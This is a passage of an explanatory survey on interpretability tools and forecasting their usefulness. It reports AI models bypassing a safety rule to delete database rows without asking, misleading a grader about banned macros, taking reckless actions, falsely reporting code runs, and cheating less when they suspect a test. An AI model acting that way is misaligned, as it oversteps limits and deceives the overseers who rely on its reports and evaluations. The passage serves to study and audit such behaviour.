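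In the earlier system card, Anthropic gave a different impression of the same test, reporting very high rates of unspoken awareness. The method there also sampled 50 tokens and counted a transcript if any one qualified, but it used a different grader. The NLA may also have changed. Whatever caused the difference, the levels in the two publications are not comparable.

The study also leaves open whether the NLA detects evaluation awareness more accurately than showing the model its transcript and asking whether it came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that asking invites the model to make new inferences and relies on an honest answer. These are good reasons to want an alternative, especially for deceptive models, but they don't show that the NLA is more accurate.

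A more demanding check is to edit a description and predict how the model's behaviour will change. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of one token, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random direction.

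The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it cannot have worked just by promoting the desired answer. This is better evidence than any of the awareness results that the model uses what the NLA describes. But the set-up was fragile, since the model's behaviour depended on the size of the reward and the experiment did not seem to replicate with the public version of the model. In another experiment, editing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time.

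### Invented details

NLAs get many details wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this on ordinary texts, where anyone can compare a description with what the model was reading. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into separate claims and check each one. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA mentioned a particular royal chronicle that the text never named. Most of the false claims are, like this one, related to the text, so a description's theme is a better guide than its details.

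The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several tokens were more likely to be true than claims appearing once. They also tried deleting claims before the reconstructor rebuilt the activation. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

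Further training does not make false claims rarer, probably because it rewards only good reconstructions. A description that names the wrong king from the right dynasty may lead to nearly the same activation as one that names the right king. If so, more training of the same kind won't solve the problem. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for their themes and checking them with other methods.

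All this evidence concerns claims about the text. An auditor mostly wants to know about the model's reasoning, and nobody has measured how often claims about reasoning are false. Repetition might be a less reliable sign that these claims are true, because a verbalizer that tends to describe models as being graded could repeat that description at every token.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes a case in which a reading is hard to check. The model tried to delete rows from a company's live database, and a safety rule blocked it. It considered handing the job back to the user, then used a workaround without asking. Just before it did so, the NLA's readings indicated that the user had already approved the deletion, though nobody had. The model may have wrongly represented the user as having agreed, which would be important to know. Or the NLA may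 have invented the approval, as it invents quotations. Comparing the reading with the transcript can't settle which happened, because the reading would mention a nonexistent approval in either case. Researchers could edit the approval out of the description, steer the model with the difference, and see whether it now stops to ask.

### Three NLAs on three models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and scored them on five tests of whether the descriptions contained information that the activations should hold. Scores rose during training on all three models, though sometimes only a little. For example, the Opus NLA went from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

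Opus 4.6 is the most capable of the three models, and its NLA did best on four of the five tests, although it reconstructed activations less accurately than the others throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the three results independent demonstrations, not a controlled comparison. All three NLAs used the same training data and read a layer two thirds of the way through the model, but they differed in training settings and computing power, so the better test results may not be due to Opus 4.6's greater capability.

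The tests also lack a baseline, and a language model given the original text would probably score highly on all five. The verbalizer is a copy of the model under study, so the Opus NLA had both a more capable verbalizer and a more capable subject. Its verbalizer may have read the activations better, or it may have made better guesses from the same vague information. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training verbalizers of different abilities on one model's activations. A true scaling series would also set each NLA's training budget by a rule, such as a constant share of the computing power used to train the model under study.

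### What Anthropic found inside successive models

Anthropic has examined the internals of a series of increasingly capable models before release. In 2025 it relied on SAEs and steering. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers compared the SAE features active at different stages of training and saw a large rise in evaluation awareness on alignment tests. The same comparison on Opus 4.6 revealed nothing particularly concerning.

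For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic also suppressed directions linked to evaluation awareness and measured the effect on behaviour. On Opus 4.6, one of the four directions had a much larger effect than the others. Suppressing it made the model voice less suspicion and behave somewhat worse in automated audits, mainly by cooperating more with misuse. Rates of blackmail and sabotage stayed near zero. The model might therefore behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test. But Anthropic points out that considering whether it is being tested may also help the model recognise misuse, in which case suppressing the direction removes a useful safeguard.

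SAEs take little enough compute to run on many transcripts. On Opus 4.6, one class of features for evaluation awareness was active for genuine reasons in about 1 in 1,000 transcripts from reinforcement learning. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that reading the results is harder because even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words. They trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation. A language model preferred its features as a description of the turn 77% of the time, but they were worse at picking out that turn from ten (74% against 95%). The experiment used a model with only 7 billion parameters.

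From Claude Mythos Preview onwards, many of the findings concern graders. Anthropic released that model in April 2026 and described it as a striking leap in capability over Opus 4.6. During training, it was told not to use macros in a task, used one anyway, and added a line to its code stating that it had not. According to NLA readings, the line was a way to mislead a grader, which the model's own text never mentioned. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internals indicated awareness of overstepping. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the same card, reports hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in the coding environments where cheating the grader was a high risk.

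For Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, an AI investigator with an NLA read the transcripts and looked for differences between the model's internal state and what it wrote. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists ten patterns. In one example, the model behaved well while supporting a dependent user over months of simulated time, but the readings described a graded exercise that nobody had mentioned. In another, the model rewrote a game's computer opponent and reported that the new version won "in my runs", but the readings indicated that the model had never run anything.

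The report is easy to identify as false because the model could not run code in that conversation. A careful reader would therefore have caught it without an NLA. The NLA adds the claim that the model internally represented the report as false when writing it, which readers cannot confirm from the transcript.

The investigator also worked mostly on transcripts from an early version of Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic's behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so it was explaining known problems more than searching for unknown ones. Anthropic concluded that none of the ten patterns indicated significant misalignment. This is reassuring about those patterns but provides little evidence about behaviour that monitoring had failed to flag. Compute limits a wider search, because running an NLA on every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, and agents' transcripts are often longer.

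Continued findings from increasingly capable models are weak evidence that interpretability tools scale. An NLA always produces a description, so plausible findings would keep appearing even if its accuracy were falling.

The latest results come closer to a measured trend. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. An investigator with white-box tools reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant the readings connected the awareness to a particular choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

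The rise may reflect a real change in the models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. But a better NLA or a better investigator could also raise the score. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Without a better estimate, a reader can't tell whether the audit makes the model look safer than it is.

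An outside experiment gives a tentative answer for one situation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task on which Claude models tend to cheat and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

This agrees with the direction of the white-box scores, but the difference between the two models is far larger than the rise from 35% to 43% would suggest. The experiments are hard to compare because peralice told the models about the test and chose the wording that seemed most revealing. Still, a simple black-box test showed a change in behaviour that no one would have expected from the white-box scores alone.

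Researchers could combine the two approaches by sorting a model's audit transcripts by white-box score, removing the cues that suggest a test, and rerunning the tasks. If the readings are right, behaviour should change mainly where the scores were high. Repeating this on each new model, with the same scoring and the same edits, would show whether the readings stay accurate as models improve, even though nobody knows what the models suspected.

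## Forecasts of what the tools will achieve, and how they came out

Researchers who examine a finished model can decide afterwards which findings count as a success. Forecasting a specific result and its probability before the experiment prevents this. Few people have made such forecasts about interpretability tools, and the best-documented attempt concerns a single paper about SAEs.

### Ten predictions about one paper

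Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, had long argued that interpretability tools should be judged by whether they are useful for engineering tasks. On 5 May 2024 he gave probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do. The paper, which described the SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, came out on 21 May, and Casper scored it the same day in *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024). The table below shortens his predictions. Longer versions appear in *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a Manifold betting page about the same ten items.

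| | What the paper might do | Probability | Casper's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have people judge whether the inputs that activate a feature make sense together | 99% | Yes |
| 2 | Pick features that look interpretable and turn them up or down | 95% | Yes |
| 3 | Give a hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4 | Fine-tune a model through its SAE features and beat standard methods | 20% | No |
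| 5 | Show that a model running through its SAE loses harmful abilities that the SAE's training data never exercised | 20% | No |
| 6 | Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
| 7 | Find and fix a new flaw that was not in the SAE's training data | 5% | No |
| 8 | Use an SAE to detect anomalies without any examples of them | 15% | No |
| 9 | Train a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No |
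| 10 | Make arbitrary edits to a model, not only edits that promising features suggested | 5% | No |

Casper expected the first three because earlier papers had done similar things, and he said none of them would show that SAEs could compete with other techniques. The first is especially easy to achieve, since even SAEs trained on networks with random layers yield features with sensible-looking labels.

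He gave the paper 1 − p points for doing something he had predicted with probability p, and −p points for not doing it. If o is 1 for something the paper did and 0 for something it didn't do, both cases come to o − p. The total is therefore the number of achievements minus the sum of the probabilities:

score = Σ(oᵢ − pᵢ) = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

Casper's probabilities add up to 2.74 for the three likely items and 1 for the seven unlikely ones. Casper therefore expected about one of the seven unlikely items to appear, but none did.

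Casper praised the experiments but concluded that the paper had underperformed. He also said he was beginning to suspect Anthropic's interpretability work of being "safety washing", meaning research that makes a company look careful without making its models safer. The score is poor evidence for either view. If the ten items are independent, his own probabilities give about a 43% chance of a score this low (−0.74 or lower).

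The ten were very good as forecasts, though. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Casper's score is 0.022, or 0.028 without the two near-certain items.

A bigger limitation is that he was predicting what Anthropic would do rather than what SAEs can do. For instance, he thought someone should try item 9 but didn't believe Anthropic was working on it. He also said items 4 and 5 would not have been interpretability even if they had succeeded. When an experiment is missing from a paper, the most likely reason is that nobody ran it, which is about equally likely whether or not the tool works.

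Later research tested something close to item 7, which Casper had given a 5% chance. In the audits of the model that exploited its grader, AI agents failed when their SAE's training data lacked the planted documents, which is consistent with that forecast.

### The replies

Chris Leong thought the criticism too strong. He argued that it had been an open question whether SAEs would work at all on a large model, and that outsiders could not test this, though they could run some of the other experiments. This is a fair point about scaling, because none of Casper's ten items gave the paper credit for it. Leong said he would lean towards Casper's view if Anthropic made no significant progress within a year on testing how robust the method was.

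Zack Davis asked why the paper's steering demonstrations did not count as a practical task. Casper replied that a fair test would start from a list of edits fixed in advance, and that the paper had not compared its edits with any other method. He had therefore counted the demonstrations under item 3 but not under item 6 or item 10. A more generous judge could have scored the paper higher under the original wording.

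Aaron Scher examined individual features and found text that was plainly about an AI system escaping control but only weakly activated the feature for that idea. An auditor who flagged text only above some activation threshold would miss such passages. Ryan Greenblatt valued the work but thought people systematically overrated it. He said that using SAEs to rule out deception would probably require far more precise tools than these.

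Casper also complained that Anthropic's publicity had led others to tell policymakers that interpretability was solved. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda blamed the investment firm a16z, which had made the claim, and pointed out that Anthropic's researchers had been open about how much remained to do. Casper called these points basically fair, but he expected that claims like the paper's, that SAEs produce interpretable features for large models, had contributed to the misconception.

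### A question that was almost bound to resolve "no"

Someone then opened a prediction market where people bet play money on whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten items within a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market stood at 16% in one snapshot before it resolved "no" on 2 June 2025.

The Manifold market's "no" adds little to Casper's own score. Three items had already happened, so a "yes" needed five of the seven that he considered unlikely. At his probabilities, the chance of that is about 1 in 1,600. The true chance was higher, because his figures were for one paper and the market allowed every lab a whole year, but "no" was still the probable answer even if SAEs were becoming useful at a good pace. Only 18 people traded. The question's creator presumed that fewer than eight of the achievements had happened and gave people a few days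 to object. There was no item-by-item check, so we can't tell from the result whether none of the seven happened that year or as many as four did.

Casper then made a second set of eight forecasts about the next SAE paper from any of three companies. These were again tied to a publication. A date would have been a better criterion, because a lab that publishes its results one at a time will do badly on a list like that. Casper acknowledged this problem in a comment, promising not to complain much if the next paper did only one thing and did it really well.

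Casper's later post *A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability* raised another wording problem. In a comment, he said he was assuming researchers could steer with the SAE features they had identified, and that identifying the problem was 80% of the challenge. That may be right, but a forecast about "finding and fixing" a flaw needs to specify beforehand whether finding it is enough.

### SAEs against a simple probe

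Google DeepMind's interpretability team also had a definite expectation of SAEs, but didn't publish it in advance. The team reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with ambitious tasks such as exposing deception, they should already do something useful that simpler tools could not. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025.

The researchers chose the task of recognising when a user wants something harmful. A linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it may learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. A probe restricted to a few SAE features is less able to do so. They expected the restricted probe to generalise better to unfamiliar prompts if those features matched the model's real concepts.

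The model was the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. They then tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. They extended some harmful prompts with *jailbreaks*, text meant to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They also made some harmful-sounding prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The test prompts used different jailbreaks and innocent instructions from those in the training set.

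The result was the opposite of what was expected. The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A single SAE feature could not separate even the training examples. A probe on about 20 features could, and did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

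One reason is that the SAEs had lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals, it scored 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The loss was barely visible on ordinary test data but mattered in new situations, which a safety monitor has to handle.

The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two groups responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless collection contained questions. They cleaned up differences like this before comparing the probes. This helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates the SAEs' value. But the researchers may have been able to find the flaw without an SAE. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*,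 found similar problems in datasets by reading the texts to which an ordinary probe responded most strongly.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on many datasets and under four kinds of difficult condition, and found no consistent advantage for SAEs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, their account of the project, reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline, at which point the improvement disappeared. The negative result is easier to trust because the researchers had wanted SAEs to do better.

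To explain why DeepMind's team changed course, Smith and colleagues cite their own experiment and other groups' disappointing results on steering, removing knowledge from models and detecting deception. The successes with proper baselines mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks. Anthropic reported an exception, in which SAEs were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology, but this advantage depended on combining information from the whole prompt. The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority while keeping SAEs as one tool among several, and speculated that the field had invested too much in that research.

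The main experiment used one model of modest size, so these results don't measure scaling. SAEs did not outperform the baseline on this task, so a scaling test could not show whether they keep an advantage in larger models.

### Whether the probe was a fair test

Sam Marks, who had led the audit of the model with the hidden objective, objected that the experiment didn't test the main claims about SAEs. Marks argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that generalise better, because the experiment's hypothesis, that a classifier does better when it depends on only a few concepts, could be false. A fairer experiment would let a person read the features a classifier uses and delete those that seem irrelevant.

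One of the DeepMind researchers answered that people care about recognising harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if a method that needs fewer resources does it better. A small shortfall would have been acceptable, but the gap was large enough to suggest that the SAEs hadn't captured the right concept, or that harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model.

A commenter in the same discussion developed the second possibility. The model might have its own concept that overlaps almost completely with what people mean by harmful intent but differs in borderline cases. A probe trained on human labels will learn the human concept, because the labels define it. A probe built on an SAE might score worse because the SAE has correctly found the model's concept. Researchers could check for this by testing how well both probes predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request,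 instead of a human label. This test would also be better for forecasting, since nobody would need to decide what counts as harmful.

Marks argued that when simple methods beat SAEs, the result should usually lower one's opinion of interpretability as a whole, because it shows that a problem thought to need these tools did not need them. He did not count the linear probe as interpretability here, since it served only as a classifier and nobody examined what it had learned. On that view, DeepMind's experiment was evidence against the need for interpretability on one task, but it left open whether an SAE gives an accurate picture of the model.

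### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks and would instead pursue what it called pragmatic interpretability. It would now judge its work by *proxy tasks*, which have measurable results and stand in for a larger aim. The team considers a proxy good if success on it would change a researcher's mind about whether there has been progress toward the larger aim.

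The team's leading example was Anthropic's use of steering to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to zero, and steering raised it to roughly 8%. The method corrected a misleading safety result even though it explained almost nothing about how the model works.

Looking back on 2024, the team thought it had wasted time improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. Nobody knew what score would be good enough, or what an SAE with a better score would let anyone do.

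Critics of the new approach worried that researchers who choose projects for their visible payoff will neglect fundamental science. Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics, and a rule that favoured results within ten years might have discouraged his work. The DeepMind team did not rule out that the ambitious programme would succeed with more time, but it thought its own approach was more promising and the field's priorities were out of balance.

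A related worry is that researchers can do well on a proxy task without making progress on the larger aim. For instance, suppressing evaluation awareness might change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to whether it suspects a test. In the discussion of *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, a commenter suggests that once a framework has enough practical uses, its elegance is stronger evidence of its general value than one more use would be. The commenter expects "enough" to be more than a few, because plenty of elegant mathematics has no use at all.

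*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the pragmatists and those who want to understand networks fully from the bottom up. It credits the pragmatists with testing their ideas against real behaviour and data, but holds that both camps miss something important. Proxy tasks have one clear advantage for testing whether interpretability scales, because researchers can repeat them on the next model and compare the results. Researchers who promise full understanding without giving a date make no prediction that results from the next model could refute.

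### The claim that SAEs find the unexpected

Many defenders of SAEs now argue mainly that SAEs are useful for discovery. Like Geiger, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) recommends SAEs for finding unknown concepts, not for acting on known ones. Most of the negative results concern known concepts. Discovery was already part of the appeal of SAEs in 2024. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, a commentary on the paper that Casper scored, points out that researchers train an SAE once per model and can then search it with little effort for anything, including concepts they didn't expect.

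The defence is reasonable. DeepMind's question-mark feature is a small example in its favour, and in June 2026 Der and colleagues at Anthropic still described SAEs as a valuable tool. But the evidence is mostly anecdotal, and Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to find the same kinds of problem in datasets, which is a reason for caution. Marks, who is more optimistic about interpretability than many of its critics, attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems that nobody anticipated. He saw more promise in correcting a model's reasoning when no available data separate the good reasons for an answer from the bad ones.

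Discovery is also harder to forecast than classification, because nobody can list unknown concepts beforehand. Someone could still predict how many problems a team using an SAE will find in a new model within a month, counting only problems that other evidence later confirms. They could then compare that number with how many a team without the SAE finds in the same time.

### Amodei's deadline

The most prominent forecast about interpretability is partly a goal. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic, the company he heads, aimed by 2027 to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models.

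Missing the goal would not refute the bet, which runs to between 2030 and 2035, though people sometimes confuse the two. Amodei also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so by his own dates the reliable tool would probably come several years after the models for which it matters most. He hoped that controls on chip exports would give democracies a lead of a year or two and that they could use part of it for interpretability, but this would cover only some of the gap.

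The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argued for government support by citing the mismatch between the five-to-ten-year estimate and forecasts of human-level AI by 2027. It attributed the estimate to "AI companies", though its source was Amodei's essay.

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* disputes the hope behind the goal, that interpretability can provide highly reliable safeguards on powerful systems. Its author had previously held that view. The essay originally set out to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, but a later note acknowledges that Amodei's claim was weaker.

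As of early December 2026, the deadline is less than a month away if "by 2027" means the start of that year, and a little over a year away if it means the end. The rest of the goal is just as hard to score, because nobody knows how many problems a frontier model has and so can't tell whether a tool detects most of them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found about 30 million features in a mid-sized model, while even a small one might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic had found at most 3% of them.

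Planted problems come closest to providing a known total against which to measure detection, and published results on them fall well short of reliable. The NLA scored 12 to 15% on the reward-model objective, and no tool clearly beat chat alone on the hardest AuditBench models. Better investigators may have raised these figures since, but the figures would have to rise a long way to count as reliable. Anthropic could make the goal testable by publishing a list of kinds of problem, a detection rate for each and an acceptable false-alarm rate.

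### Writing a forecast about the next model

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A forecast about a model that doesn't exist yet can meet all three conditions if it is worded precisely enough to leave little room for judgment about whether it came true.

The forecaster first fixes the recipe for the tool, because changing it after seeing the new model would mean testing a different tool. The tool itself can't stay fixed, since a new SAE or NLA has to be trained for every model. The recipe includes the training data, the rule for choosing a layer, the share of computing power, and the instructions to the investigator. The forecast should also specify whether the investigator stays the same or improves along with the models, since these correspond to the two standards of effort.

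A separate team then plants behaviours in copies of the new model, using several methods, and leaves some copies clean. It keeps the list sealed until the audit is over. A behaviour may fail to take hold, or show up much more weakly than in the previous model. The team needs a rule for excluding such cases, and must apply it before any auditor sees the copies.

The tool's baseline should be the best black-box method available, with the same investigator and the same budget. Kantamneni and colleagues often saw an SAE's advantage disappear once they worked harder on the alternative, so the forecast should specify how much effort goes into tuning each method.

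Whether a forecast comes true can also depend on the choice of score. Smith and colleagues warn against averaging label quality over all of an SAE's features, because a feature that is rarely active then counts as much as one that is always active. Suppose 99 features are each active on 0.1% of words and have labels that score 0.9, and one more is active on half of all words and has a label that scores 0.1. The plain average is 0.89, but the average weighted by how often each feature is active is 0.23. A forecaster who chose between these averages after seeing the results could report either success or failure.

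Finally, the forecast needs a threshold and a deadline. The deadline should be set relative to the model's release, and a test unfinished by then should count as a failure. Otherwise, developers could postpone an unwelcome result indefinitely. Someone other than the forecaster should judge the outcome.

In an invented example, an investigator with an NLA finds 50 of 100 planted behaviours in the current model, and the best black-box method finds 30. Before the next model comes out, an optimist and a sceptic each give probabilities for three statements about an audit due within 90 days of its release.

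| Statement about the next model | Optimist | Sceptic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The investigator with an NLA finds at least 40 of 100 behaviours | 90% | 60% | Yes (44) |
| It finds at least 15 more than the black-box method | 70% | 20% | No (8 more) |
| It wrongly accuses at most 5 of 50 clean copies | 80% | 70% | Yes (3) |

Their Brier scores are

optimist: (0.1² + 0.7² + 0.2²) / 3 = 0.18

sceptic: (0.4² + 0.2² + 0.3²) / 3 = 0.10.

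Lower is better, so the sceptic did better, entirely because of the statement about the lead. On the other two, the optimist was closer.

The scores rank the forecasters, but to judge whose view of the tool is right, a reader should compare the probabilities each gave to the actual results. If the three statements are independent, the optimist gave the results a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.216 and the sceptic 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.336. A reader who began at even odds should now give the optimist's view a probability of 39%. The shortfall in the lead alone would have lowered it to 27%, but the other two results favour the optimist. One generation of models is therefore not enough to settle the disagreement. If the next two generations came out the same way, with the same forecast probabilities, the optimist's view would fall to about 21%.

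The threshold is 15 because a tool with no real advantage would rarely reach it. This would happen about 2% of the time with 100 behaviours, assuming the two methods' successes are independent. A tool whose true lead was still 20 would fall short of 15 about one time in five, so even a convinced optimist shouldn't give the second statement a probability much above 80%. With only 25 behaviours, chance would have a larger effect on the result, and the statement would be far less informative.

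No developer or outside group seems to have published a forecast of this kind before a model's release. Casper gave probabilities but no procedure, and Amodei gave a year without saying how success would be measured. Kane and colleagues set criteria in advance for deciding which models showed their planted behaviours, but those models already existed. One obstacle is the cost of planting 100 behaviours in a frontier model, which means training and storing 100 altered versions of it. Another is that only the developer can plant behaviours in a model before its release. Outside researchers could start with a family of open models whose developers regularly release new generations, and publish their probabilities before the next one appears.
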